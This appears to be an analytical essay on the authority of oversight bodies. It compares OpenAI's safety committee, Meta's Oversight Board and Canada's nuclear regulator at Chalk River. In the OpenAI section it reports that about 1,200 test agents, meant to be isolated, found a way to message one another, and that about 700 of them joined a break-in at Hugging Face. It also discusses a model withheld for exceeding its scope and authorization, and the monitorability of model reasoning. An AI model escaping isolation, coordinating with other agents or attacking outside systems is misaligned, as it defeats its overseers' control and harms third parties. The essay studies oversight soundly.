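The committee's independence is limited. Until recently, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so his colleagues on the committee were overseeing a company they also helped run. The attorneys general required the nonprofit to have, by late October 2026, a second director who served it alone. In September the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later evaluated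 AI models for the US government. He joined the committee and is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so his appointment appears to meet the requirement.

Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help its part-time directors oversee the company. OpenAI has not published the contract that contains the approval right or explained which decisions count as "safety and security". The conditions listed in the progress report include no protection against removal for the committee's members. The board could apparently replace most of a committee that resisted it, although removing Kolter would be awkward because the memorandum names him.

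### Two delays and no pushback

Kolter testified at the Musk trial on 12 May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models," according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, reported the same remark. Kolter added that on many other occasions the committee had delayed a model by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. The public still doesn't know which models these were or what worried the committee.

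The two delays are better evidence of the committee's authority than a high approval rate would be. An AI company loses money and prestige by being late to market, and the committee apparently made OpenAI accept those losses. But managers did not oppose the delays, so there was no open conflict. They may have given in because they knew the committee would win, particularly with two attorneys general watching. Or the committee may have asked only for delays that managers could easily accept, perhaps because their own safety staff also wanted more time.

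Kolter's choice of verb doesn't show whether the committee ordered the delays or only asked for them, since people who can give orders often phrase them as requests. It would help to know how long each delay lasted, whether OpenAI had already fixed a launch date, and whether its safety staff had recommended waiting. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to use its first annual report on its mission, which the attorneys general also made a condition, to disclose when and how the committee used its power.

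OpenAI has also publicly held models back. In August 2026 it slowed development of its Astra model because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, as *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reported. The company's preparedness framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, required it to slow down. In late September it decided not to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026). Both decisions must have been expensive, and they are evidence that OpenAI's leadership will sometimes give up a launch for safety. But they can't show whether the committee could have forced it to, because leadership publicly presented the delays as its own policy.

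A power over releases also does little when a model causes harm before its release, as happened that summer. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of unreleased models running as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed the tests. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were behind the break-in, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

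According to Not For Private Gain, nobody outside OpenAI seems to know whether the committee heard about the earlier warning signs. If it did and let the tests continue, that reflects on its judgment more than on its authority. If nobody told it, the company bypassed it, perhaps unintentionally, as with the launch of ChatGPT. The 2025 conditions cover model development as well as release, so the committee could arguably have stepped in. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the company's investigation of the incident.

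### Three dismissals

OpenAI also asked outsiders to investigate, mainly METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI. METR worked with another safety group, Redwood Research. OpenAI let them examine internal records, and they published their findings on 26 August. On 12 September Altman promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access to the company, similar to what employees have.

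Less than three weeks later, on 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization. OpenAI confirmed the dismissals that day. The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Wang was a program manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

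OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). On 9 October, after the researchers had responded publicly, the company wrote on X that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It added that the decisions "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

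An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that there had been a "pattern of misconduct" but didn't directly say which policies the three researchers had broken, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). OpenAI also gave reporters an internal memo in which a research leader praised the researchers' contributions to safety and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

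OpenAI was not quite consistent about METR. It did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini. But NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's position that each of the three broke the rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. That wording implies that contact with an evaluator was at least part of the complaint.

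The researchers each described a different reason. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only orally, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said it gave him no details of what he had said or when. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni recalled being told on his exit call that he spoke too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked company secrets. He denied ever sharing any. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

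OpenAI told Wang the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email, which had no apparent connection to METR. According to Wang, OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove that access when she asked. She said the executive's messages were mixed in with her own, and that she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

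On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council because, they explained, those bodies were responsible for overseeing safety. They did not ask for their jobs back, but asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors and not to use the dismissals as a pretext for dropping METR. They also asked it to keep its models "monitorable", meaning that people can still follow a model's reasoning and catch bad behavior, and to protect open discussion between its staff and outside safety researchers.

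Monitorability was a contentious subject. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, had reported that a new technique behind Astra raised security concerns. The three denied being the source and said the article had undermined their work, since Balesni was trying to get several companies to agree on limits. They had also heard a rumor that a board-level memo had been shared, an accusation OpenAI had never put to them. The letter ends with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", a slogan employees posted in November 2023 in support of Altman.

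OpenAI replied that it agreed with the recommendations and was still committed to outside evaluators. METR declined to comment to NPR. On 11 October Bot Mutiny noted that its sources reported no outside review of either side's account.

### May staff talk to an outside evaluator?

The three researchers were employees rather than overseers in the strict sense, but overseers depended on people like them. METR had no power to compel OpenAI and saw only what the company let it see. Korbak's job was to help METR understand that material. If leadership can dismiss such a person for being too forthcoming, an evaluator's access depends on leadership's goodwill, whatever Altman has promised. The dismissals could in principle test whether staff may take a concern to an outside evaluator against leadership's wishes.

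The test works only if Korbak and Balesni stayed within their instructions. If they instead handed over material without permission, even a company that sincerely wanted METR to see a great deal might dismiss them to protect its secrets from competitors and thieves. The dismissals would then show that OpenAI enforces its confidentiality rules, as most employers do.

OpenAI dismissed METR's main technical contact five weeks after METR published its findings. This looks suspicious, but employees whose job is to talk to outsiders are also the most likely to break a rule about doing so. The coincidence would therefore not be very surprising whether OpenAI was retaliating or enforcing the rule.

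Some evidence suggests that OpenAI was not punishing opinions. Bot Mutiny, citing CNBC, reports that all three had posted in September in favor of slowing AI development or about safety concerns. But by Korbak and colleagues' own count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition in favor of such "pacing", so if OpenAI had wanted to get rid of people with that view, it had hundreds to choose from. This weakens the charge of retaliation for speaking out, but it does much less to answer the charge about METR, because few employees had a job like Korbak's.

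OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the letter describes the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented, with "internal policies" that "were being developed in real time". If that is right, the company dismissed people under rules that had barely settled, but it is also easier to believe that Korbak crossed a line without noticing. The researchers flatly deny leaking to The Information. They are more careful about their contact with outsiders, writing that at no point do they "believe" they went beyond their jobs.

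OpenAI's refusal to give details in public is weak evidence against it, because employers seldom discuss dismissals and may be expecting a lawsuit. Its silence toward the researchers, if they describe it correctly, would be harder to excuse, because it could reply to them privately. Balesni invited the company to write to them directly with any specific concern and predicted that it wouldn't.

Some of the damage to oversight doesn't depend on who is right. An employee who knows that METR's contact lost his job, but not which rule he broke, would sensibly tell METR less. The researchers say that their former colleagues are already afraid to speak, though the researchers are not neutral and no longer work there. They asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. A written rule would reassure nervous employees more than the company's general agreement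 with the letter, and it would make any similar dismissal in the future much easier to judge.

The committee has its own reason to find out what happened, because contact with the safety teams is one of its two sources of information. The contract defining its powers is private, so it is unclear whether the committee may review the dismissal of a safety researcher. According to the letter, Balesni did his work with other companies in discussion with OpenAI's executives and members of its board, so some directors should already know whether that part of his account is true and may be able to tell the committee.

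## Meta and its Oversight Board, 2021 to 2026

OpenAI has not published the contract that defines its safety committee's powers. Meta's Oversight Board is much easier to study, because its charter and bylaws are public, it publishes its decisions with reasons, and Meta must publish a reply. The Board's members, about twenty outside experts, review Meta's decisions to remove or keep content on Facebook and Instagram. Since 2021 Meta has removed posts on the Board's orders, refused some of its advice, and, without telling the Board first, rewritten rules that the Board helps to interpret.

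### What the Board can decide

The Oversight Board's charter (2023) limits it to asking Meta for information, interpreting Meta's content rules, ordering Meta to allow or remove content, upholding or reversing a decision such as putting a warning screen on a post, and publishing its reasons. Its decision on each case binds Meta unless carrying it out could break the law. Meta and users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can bring cases, and the Board chooses which to take. Meta sometimes refers a question about a whole account, and the Board's answer is also binding.

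Apart from its rulings on posts, everything the Board produces is advice. Under the Board's current bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), Meta has seven days to carry out a ruling on a post and 60 days to respond publicly to a recommendation, which it may reject. The same applies to a policy advisory opinion, a longer study of one of Meta's policies that the company may request. If copies of a post are still online after a ruling, Meta decides whether it has the technical and operational capacity to act on them.

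The Board depends on Meta for facts. Meta may decline a request if it decides that the Board doesn't reasonably need the information, or that there are technical, legal, privacy or safety obstacles.

The Board also depends on Meta for money, though less directly. Meta pays into a trust, which pays the Board's members and staff, and Meta can't take back what it has paid in. The trustees may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how the member decided a case, and the bylaws also require two-thirds of the Board to vote for the removal. Members of OpenAI's safety committee apparently lack this protection. But Meta appoints the trustees, and after an initial commitment of at least six years, it decides how much more to pay. Meta can't amend the charter without the agreement of a majority of the trustees and a majority of the Board, but it can stop paying without amending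 the charter.

### Trump's suspension

On 6 January 2021, while a mob was inside the US Capitol, President Trump posted a video and a written statement praising the people involved. Facebook (the company renamed itself Meta later that year) removed both posts and blocked him from posting for 24 hours. The next day it made the block indefinite. Two weeks later, it asked the Board whether it had been right.

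In May, the Oversight Board ruled in *Case decision 2021-001-FB-FBR* (2021) that Trump's posts had severely broken Facebook's rules and that the company was justified in suspending him. But it found that the rules did not provide for an indefinite suspension. They allowed Facebook to remove posts, suspend an account for a fixed period or disable it permanently. The Board gave Facebook six months to choose a penalty and justify it, and declined to choose one itself. It thought Facebook had imposed a vague penalty and then referred the case to "avoid its responsibilities". Michael McConnell, a Stanford law professor and one of the Board's co-chairs, complained to NPR about Facebook handing the Board "politically controversial hot potatoes", according to Northwest Public Broadcasting's *Facebook Ban On Donald Trump Will Hold, At Least For Now*.

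Facebook gave way. Nick Clegg (2021), its head of global affairs, promised in *Oversight Board Upholds Facebook’s Decision to Suspend Donald Trump’s Accounts* to work out a "clear and proportionate" response. In June the company replaced the indefinite suspension with a two-year one.

This conflict was unusual because the Board refused a power that Facebook's leadership wanted to give it, the power to decide when former President Trump could return. The Board wanted Facebook to make that decision and take the blame for it. The Board prevailed, but complying probably did Facebook little harm beyond some embarrassment. The two agreed on the question most people cared about, whether Facebook should have suspended Trump at all. So the case can't show whether Facebook would have obeyed an order to reinstate him at once or ban him for life.

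The Board gave up a good chance to test its authority over Facebook's leadership, but it had a respectable reason. Its job is to check Facebook's decisions against the company's own rules and human rights commitments, and an overseer that invents penalties that the rules don't contain is starting to manage the company.

The case also showed how little the Board can do when Meta withholds information. Of the Board's 46 questions, Facebook declined to answer seven entirely and two in part. The Board had asked, among other things, how the news feed affected the visibility of Trump's posts and whether officeholders or their staff had contacted Facebook about the suspension. Facebook's reasons for declining were of the kinds the bylaws permit. The Board couldn't force Facebook to answer, so it reported the refusals publicly.

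### Cambodia's prime minister

On 9 January 2023 Hun Sen, the prime minister of Cambodia, gave a speech streamed live on his Facebook page. He told opponents who accused his party of stealing votes to choose between the "legal system" and "a bat", and spoke of sending gangsters to their homes. Meta's specialists concluded that the video broke the rule against threats of violence, but they left it up because they considered it newsworthy. It drew about 600,000 views. A user appealed, and Meta also referred the case to the Board.

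In *Cambodian prime minister* (2023), published that June, the Oversight Board ordered Meta to take the video down. It also called on Meta to suspend Hun Sen's Facebook page and Instagram account for six months, citing his long record of intimidating opponents and his use of social media to do it. The order was binding, but the suspension was only a recommendation.

Meta removed the video, but in August it refused to suspend the accounts. It explained why in *Video of a Speech from the Cambodian Prime Minister* (2023). After the Trump decision, Meta had written a protocol for restricting public figures' accounts during civil unrest, to meet the Board's objection to indefinite suspensions. It now argued that the protocol was for short crises, and that using it in a country with lasting repression could lead to the kind of indefinite suspension the Board had criticized. Meta also found that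 conditions in Cambodia did not meet its criteria for a crisis, and pointed out that Cambodians relied on Facebook for independent news.

The last of these reasons is serious. The argument from the protocol is weaker, because the Board had asked for a suspension of a definite length, six months. Meta had also set the protocol's limits itself, and it also refused the Board's request to extend the protocol to countries where people live under a continuing threat of state violence.

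This is the most useful of the conflicts for measuring the Board's authority. The Board made two demands about the same man in the same document, so differences in its reputation or the quality of its reasoning can hardly explain why Meta obeyed one and refused the other. Only the demand Meta obeyed was binding, which may explain the difference.

But the two demands also carried very different risks for Meta. It had almost nothing to lose by taking down a speech more than five months old, but suspending Hun Sen might have lost it access to Cambodia. After the Board's decision, Hun Sen shut down his own Facebook account and suggested that he might block the platform in the country, according to VOA Khmer. His government barred the Board's 22 members from visiting. When Meta refused to suspend him, the government announced that the company could go on operating there, according to Radio Free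 Asia's *Meta rejects its oversight board’s advice to suspend Hun Sen’s Facebook account*. Meta might well have resisted a binding order to suspend him, but the Board didn't issue one, and its charter mentions only a power over content. The Board could rule on Trump's suspension because Facebook had asked it to.

### The users who get a second look

Cross-check is Meta's system for giving some posts an extra review before removing them. Much of the attention has gone to its lists of prominent users, such as politicians, news organizations and business partners. The extra review prevents mistakes, but a harmful post by somebody famous can stay up while it waits. Meta asked the Board for an opinion on the program and received 32 numbered recommendations about how to run it, plus one about reporting progress. In its published reply, Meta undertook to implement 11 of the 32 fully and 15 in part.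 It was still assessing one, which was to notify users on the lists and let them opt out. It refused these five:

- Let users apply for a place on the lists under published criteria.
- Require listed users to make an explicit commitment to follow the content rules and to acknowledge the program's own rules.
- Publicly mark the accounts of listed state actors, political candidates, business partners and media organizations.
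- Tell anyone who reports a post from a marked account that special procedures apply and that a decision may take longer.
- Publish figures on the harm that delay causes, such as how many views rule-breaking posts collect while they await review.

Meta reasonably feared that people would try to game an application system and that attackers would target accounts marked as special. It said it rejected the advice on user commitments, public marking and notices to people who report posts because it wanted to keep the lists secret. It was much more willing to accept advice about its internal work, such as clearing the backlog of posts awaiting review and using more reviewers who speak the relevant language.

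Some of Meta's partial acceptances were close to refusals. The Board wanted employees from more than one team to take part in adding anyone to a list. Meta replied that involving more staff would come at a "high cost" and that audits and quality checks would serve the same purpose. The Board also wanted the review of posts that matter for human rights to be free of business considerations. Meta answered that such considerations would always be part of its operations and that it would keep refining its safeguards. It labeled both answers "implementing in part".

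Meta accepted 26 of the 32 recommendations, or 81 percent, if every partial acceptance counts. That is a good rate for an advisory body, but it doesn't account for the importance of the five recommendations Meta refused.

One of Meta's refusals may have mattered in 2026. Before the US midterm elections, Meta wrongly removed an Instagram account belonging to No Kings, a protest movement. That October, the Oversight Board (2026) wrote that Meta's systems for preventing mistakes should have caught the error, and that it was still unclear why the movement's accounts were not in cross-check. If Meta had accepted the Board's advice on applications, the organizers could have applied for a listing. Nobody can know whether they would have applied, or whether a listing would have prevented the removal.

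### January 2025

On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Trump's second inauguration, Meta announced that it was ending its US fact-checking program, in which outside organizations judged whether posts were false. It also relaxed its rules on hateful speech. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called Trump's election victory a "cultural tipping point".

McConnell told NPR that the change to the hate-speech rules "came as a surprise to us" (Hetzner, 2025, *Meta's oversight board blindsided by Mark Zuckerberg's decision*). Speaking for himself, he said it looked like "buckling to political pressure". Days earlier, he and three colleagues had issued a much milder statement, which welcomed changes that served trust and free speech and said they looked forward to working with Meta on the details.

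Meta bypassed the Board on the new policy, but it had no duty to consult the Board and did not override any decision. Under the charter, the Board gives policy advice when it decides a case or when Meta requests an opinion, and Meta had not requested one.

This bypass mattered far more to users than Meta's refusal over Hun Sen, because the new rules on hateful speech affected everything posted on Facebook or Instagram, while a ruling affects one post and perhaps its copies.

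Meta could have asked the Board, as it had about cross-check and later would about which countries were unsuitable for the system that replaced the American fact-checkers. If McConnell was right about the politics, Meta had a practical reason not to ask. The Board's opinion on that system took four months, and the inauguration was 13 days away. More generally, a company that chooses when to ask for advice can save its requests for questions on which it could accept any answer. An outsider can then learn very little about the adviser's influence from the number of requests.

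The Board could respond only by waiting for cases and attaching recommendations to its decisions. It decided 11 cases in April. The Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* criticizes Meta for announcing the January changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and without saying what it had done to check their effects on human rights. The Board made 17 recommendations, including that Meta assess how the new rules affected immigrants and LGBTQIA+ people, among others, and report back every six months. But it had no power to suspend the rules in the meantime.

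The Board let Meta leave up two videos about transgender people and two images of South Africa's apartheid-era flag, but ordered the company to remove two anti-migrant posts and three that encouraged violence during the British riots of 2024. Meta's spokesperson welcomed the decisions "that leave up or restore content" and did not mention the others, according to a Reuters story in BusinessWorld, *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*.

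Verfassungsblog's *The Meta Oversight Board in the Trump Era* (2025) argues, more worryingly, that the Board seemed to be growing more tolerant of harmful and discriminatory speech. If so, Meta's change of direction was influencing the Board as well as Meta's own staff. The evidence was thin. The commentary drew on only the first six decisions after the change, and the Board maintained that the new policies had not affected how it decided the 11 cases. Some drift is still likely in the long run, because the Board's charter requires it to judge posts by policies and values that Meta writes.

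### Community Notes in 16 countries

Meta replaced the American fact-checkers with Community Notes, a system in which users write short notes that add context to posts. An algorithm publishes a note only if enough users who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. This time Meta asked the Board before acting, and in November 2025 the Board agreed to advise it on extending the system beyond the United States.

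However, Meta asked the Board only which factors should lead it to leave a country out of Community Notes, and how to weigh them. It did not ask whether notes worked better or worse than fact-checkers. It also gave the Board, in confidence, only a few high-level figures from the American launch, such as the number of notes published and the average time they took to reach consensus. The Board therefore couldn't assess how well the system had performed in the United States, the only country that had it.

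Its opinion came out on 26 March 2026. In the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, the advice is to keep notes out of several kinds of country, at least at first:

- countries with repressive governments and weak civil societies, until Meta could show that it protects the identity of people who write notes
- countries with a history of large, organized disinformation networks
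- countries in a crisis or a long conflict
- countries where people face persistent obstacles to getting online

The Board also urged caution around elections and wherever ethnic, religious or political divisions are too complicated for the algorithm to represent. It asked Meta to report every six months during the initial expansion, with the criteria it used and evidence of how it had applied them to each country. The Board would count its recommendation as implemented when Meta submitted the first report.

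Meta replied that it was "implementing in part". It writes in its *Community Notes PAO* that it intends to tell the Board about "any criteria we consider" and to discuss with the Board what the reports should look like.

In September Meta announced tests in 16 Latin American countries. The Oversight Board (2026) responded on 10 September with a partly approving statement.

| What the Board wanted | What it reported on 10 September 2026 |
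|---|---|
| Careful tests, with monitoring, before any wider launch | Meta is following this advice |
| A country-by-country analysis of the risks, with reports on the criteria | The Board has not received the first report, and some of the listed risks "certainly exist" in some of the countries |
| Openness about how notes perform, with data for researchers | The Board asks again, and wants the American results before any expansion |
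| No use of notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking | Meta's announcement refers to phasing out fact-checking, and the Board urges it not to base that on notes |

Meta may not have been late with the report, since less than six months had passed since the opinion and a test is arguably not yet an expansion. But it had already picked the 16 countries, so a later report could explain the choice but was unlikely to change it. Meta may have weighed the Board's factors for each country and judged a limited test safe enough, or it may have picked the countries on commercial grounds. The Board had asked for the report so that it could tell which.

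Meta bypassed the Board when it made its January 2025 announcement, but here it did refer the matter to the Board. However, Meta never asked whether it should keep its fact-checkers outside the United States, so the Board had no say on that question.

### What 75 percent counts

Khaled Mansour, one of the Board's co-chairs, writes in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* that Meta has implemented 75 percent of the Board's recommendations in full or in part since 2021, but does not say which of Meta's responses this figure includes. Turner (2026) reports in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025.

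Mansour mainly discusses seven recommendations from March 2026, which illustrate what such a rate can contain. After ruling on a fabricated video that seemed to show an attack on Israel during its conflict with Iran in June 2025, the Board advised Meta on how to handle deceptive AI-generated video in general. Meta responded on 8 May.

| Meta's answer | Number | What it concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Partly implemented | 3 | Information on where a video came from, detection tools, watermarks |
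| Under assessment | 2 | More consistent "High Risk" labels, and a clear explanation of the penalties for not disclosing AI content |
| Existing work | 1 | Spotting dangerous misinformation in a crisis without relying only on outside partners |
| Declined | 1 | A separate set of rules for AI-generated content |

Meta fully implemented none of the seven recommendations. The success rate is three out of seven, or 43 percent, if partial implementation counts, and 57 percent if existing work counts too. It will rise to 86 percent if Meta eventually carries out part of the two recommendations it was assessing. That would still leave out the recommendation the Board had hoped would connect all the others.

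Reading the 43 percent as a decline from 75 would be unfair, since these were first answers and the overall rate includes recommendations that Meta has had years to work on. But Mansour mentions that a few earlier assessments had lasted more than two years.

The Board has its own scheme for grading Meta, which is stricter than Meta's. It sorts recommendations into seven categories, explained in the Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations*. The main difference is that the Board wants to see published proof. The two sets of labels match up only roughly:

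| Meta's label | Where the Board might put it |
|---|---|
| Implementing fully | Implementation demonstrated through published information, if Meta publishes the proof. Otherwise, implementation that Meta reported but did not demonstrate |
| Implementing in part | Partial implementation demonstrated through published information, or progress reported, or "omitted, declined or reframed" |
| Work Meta already does | Reported or described as existing work, without published information to demonstrate it |
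| Assessing feasibility | Progress reported, and perhaps later "declined after feasibility assessment" |
| No further action | Omitted, declined or reframed |

The Board's seventh category is for recommendations still awaiting a first response.

The label "implementing in part" needs the most care, because it can mean that Meta is doing half of what the Board wanted or something else entirely. The appendix to Meta's report for the second half of 2025 has several examples. It lists 89 recommendations and marks 21 as complete, some of which it also marks as implemented only "in part".

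Two of these recommendations concern CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to study posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta replaced it with the Content Library. The Board wanted former CrowdTangle users to get access to the new service within three weeks. It would consider this done when Meta gave it a complete list of those users and showed that at least 75 percent had received access in time. Meta improved the application process, declined to share any list on privacy grounds, and marked the recommendation complete. The Board also wanted a survey showing that at least 75 percent of researchers could continue their work with the new service. Meta described the feedback it had collected and the features it had added, reported no survey, and closed that recommendation too.

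In its 2021 Trump decision, the Board asked Meta to publish how many accounts and pages it restricts, by region and country. Meta marked this complete in the second half of 2025, pointing to reports it publishes under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Those reports cover only EU countries, and the law requires Meta to publish them. This counts as a success for the Board in an implementation rate, but it is at least as good evidence of the EU's authority.

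Meta's reply on Community Notes also counts as partial implementation. Because Meta treats the opinion as a single recommendation, its implementation rate for that opinion is 100 percent. By the Board's own standard, Meta had not yet implemented the recommendation at all when the September tests were announced.

A rate also gives every recommendation the same weight. Meta partly accepted two of the six in the Hun Sen case. One was about reviewing long videos more accurately. The other was to explain publicly every action against the account of a head of state or senior official, and Meta said it might do so case by case. Each of these counts as much as Meta's refusal to suspend Hun Sen, who had threatened to have his opponents beaten while he was prime minister.

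The Board itself has made this sort of criticism of Meta. In its October 2026 statement, it complained that Meta tends to cite broad activity figures, such as the number of accounts removed, but has no public measure of how effective its election work is.

The 75 percent rate still shows that Meta reads the Board's recommendations, answers them and often does something related to them. If the rate were 10 percent, it would be hard to believe that Meta took the Board seriously at all.

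### The case for the Board

The best argument for the Board is that Meta complies with the Board's binding rulings. By the time Facebook announced its response to the first rulings, issued in January 2021, it had already restored the content in three of the cases (Bickert, 2021, *Responding to the Oversight Board's First Decisions*). It set a fixed penalty for Trump within the time allowed. It also removed Hun Sen's video, although it had chosen to leave it up and had reason to placate his government.

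Nobody seems to have published a full audit of Meta's compliance, so the claim that Meta has obeyed every ruling rests largely on Meta's own statements. I still think it is probably true, or close to it. The bylaws require the Board to report every year on how promptly Meta carries out its decisions, and the Board has been quick to complain publicly about much smaller things. If Meta had openly defied a ruling, the Board would have had good reason to say so.

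How much authority Meta's compliance shows depends on how strongly Meta wanted to do the opposite. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes "summary" decisions, which the Board issues when Meta changes its mind about a post after the Board has selected the case. Meta had therefore stopped resisting before these rulings, which made up two of the 11 decisions in April 2025. In the others, Meta conceded a post or two out of billions, often months after anybody was likely to read them. A leader with no respect for the overseer might obey such rulings because obeying is less damaging than a scandal.

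On the other hand, a company that had given in 200 times on small matters would find it awkward to refuse the next order, even an expensive one. Meta has publicly promised to obey, and journalists would notice if it didn't. This gives the Board some real authority over individual posts, including those by powerful people. Users whose posts Meta wrongly removed can sometimes get them back.

The second argument is that the Board's advice has changed how Meta works. The Board credits its recommendations with the "AI info" labels that tell users when a post is AI-generated, and with warning screens that Meta uses instead of removing posts. Turner reports that Meta now tells more users when it has removed their content because a government reported it as illegal. Within a year, the share who received a notice rose by 9 percent on Facebook and 16 percent on Instagram, and it approached 100 percent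 for content restricted under local law. The protocol for public figures came out of the Trump case. Meta also agreed to separate, as far as it could, the names on its cross-check lists that serve its business from those that serve human rights.

Turner works for Meta, and both Meta and the Board have an interest in showing that the Board is useful. It's also hard to know which of these changes Meta would have made anyway. But the public-figures protocol is fairly solid evidence of the Board's influence, because Meta says it wrote the protocol to address the Board's objection, and it kept to that account even while refusing the Board's request about Hun Sen. An adviser can have this kind of influence without being able to win an open conflict.

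### After 2028

The Board's members are well protected from dismissal, but the Board itself is much less protected from running out of money. In 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year for the next three years. It has since added enough to fund the Board through 2028, according to *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, a notice by another co-chair, Paolo Carozza. Carozza also reported that Meta had renewed its promise to refer difficult cases and to answer recommendations in public.

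Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* gives a gloomier account. Its sources said Meta cut the Board's funding significantly in 2026, signaled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and told members it might pay nothing after that. Staff were expecting another round of layoffs while the two sides negotiated. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026) dates the Platformer article to early April 2026.

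Meta was looking for savings to pay for its AI infrastructure and was also moving much of its safety work from people to automated systems, so the cuts may have nothing to do with any particular ruling. There isn't enough evidence to treat them as punishment for the Board's rebuke of April 2025. But the Board's position is weak whatever Meta's motive is. Its members have to decide cases against Meta while negotiating with it over whether there will be a Board in 2029. Meta can wait for the money to run out without dismissing anyone or breaking the charter.

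One option in the negotiations was for the trust to set up a new body that would do similar work for other technology platforms. Meta could not easily prevent this, because the trust could use money that Meta can no longer take back. But the Board's rulings bind Meta only because Meta agreed to be bound, and a new body would have to persuade other companies to do the same.

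## Canada's nuclear regulator and the Chalk River reactor, 2007 to 2009

In December 2007 the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, which licenses the country's reactors, insisted on a hearing before an old reactor at Chalk River could restart without all the safety equipment in its licence. Hospitals were running short of the medical isotopes the reactor made, and Parliament passed a law to restart it at once. Five weeks later the cabinet removed Linda Keen as the commission's president. As a member of the commission, Keen had protection similar to that of Meta's Oversight Board members, whom Meta can't dismiss for how they decide a case, but she did not have it as president.

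### Two pumps

The reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, was more than 50 years old and supplied over half of the world's medical isotopes, radioactive substances that doctors use to diagnose and treat cancer and heart disease. Hospitals can't stockpile them because they decay quickly. Technetium, for example, loses half its radioactivity in six hours, and the material it comes from loses half in less than three days.

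Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a federally owned company, ran the reactor. Cooling water had to keep flowing through it even after an earthquake or a power cut, so the licence required AECL to connect two pumps to an emergency power supply. According to the Federal Court's *Reasons for Judgment and Judgment* (2009), it emerged in November 2007 that AECL had connected neither pump, and the company confirmed this in writing. Keen later told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Natural Resources that AECL had assured the commission at least three times that the emergency power was in place (*Evidence*, 2008).

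AECL had already shut the reactor for routine maintenance and decided to keep it shut. One of its senior executives told the commission on 6 December that this was the "only safe and prudent action". At the same meeting, Keen told the company that the commission would otherwise have ordered it to keep the reactor shut.

In this conflict, the commission is the overseer and Prime Minister Stephen Harper's Conservative cabinet is the leadership. The commission regulated a government-owned company, and both bodies reported to Parliament through the natural resources minister, Gary Lunn. Keen had repeatedly told ministers and their officials that this was a problem.

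### From a phone call to a law

On 27 November AECL proposed restarting the reactor with one pump connected. The commission replied that this would require a change to the licence, and therefore a hearing and a safety case, a documented argument that the reactor would be safe enough in that state. AECL dropped the idea on 2 December and revived it on 7 December. The commission offered to speed up the process, and Keen said it would have met within 24 hours of receiving a complete application, instead of the usual 60 days.

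On 5 December, Lunn told both sides that AECL had "dropped the ball" and asked them to work together. Keen saw nothing improper in that. On Saturday 8 December, he called again and asked the commission to hold a hearing immediately so that it could approve a restart. Keen replied that she was still waiting for AECL's application.

Accounts differ on how far Lunn went in the second call. Keen testified that she and a colleague who was listening had "absolutely no doubt" that he was telling the commission what to decide. The health minister, Tony Clement, told the same committee that the government had wanted a quick hearing without directing its result. The difference matters because the government's guide for ministers forbade them to intervene in specific decisions of such bodies. But the Federal Court's summary of Lunn's request for a hearing included the words "so as to approve," which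 suggests that he had at least made his preference known.

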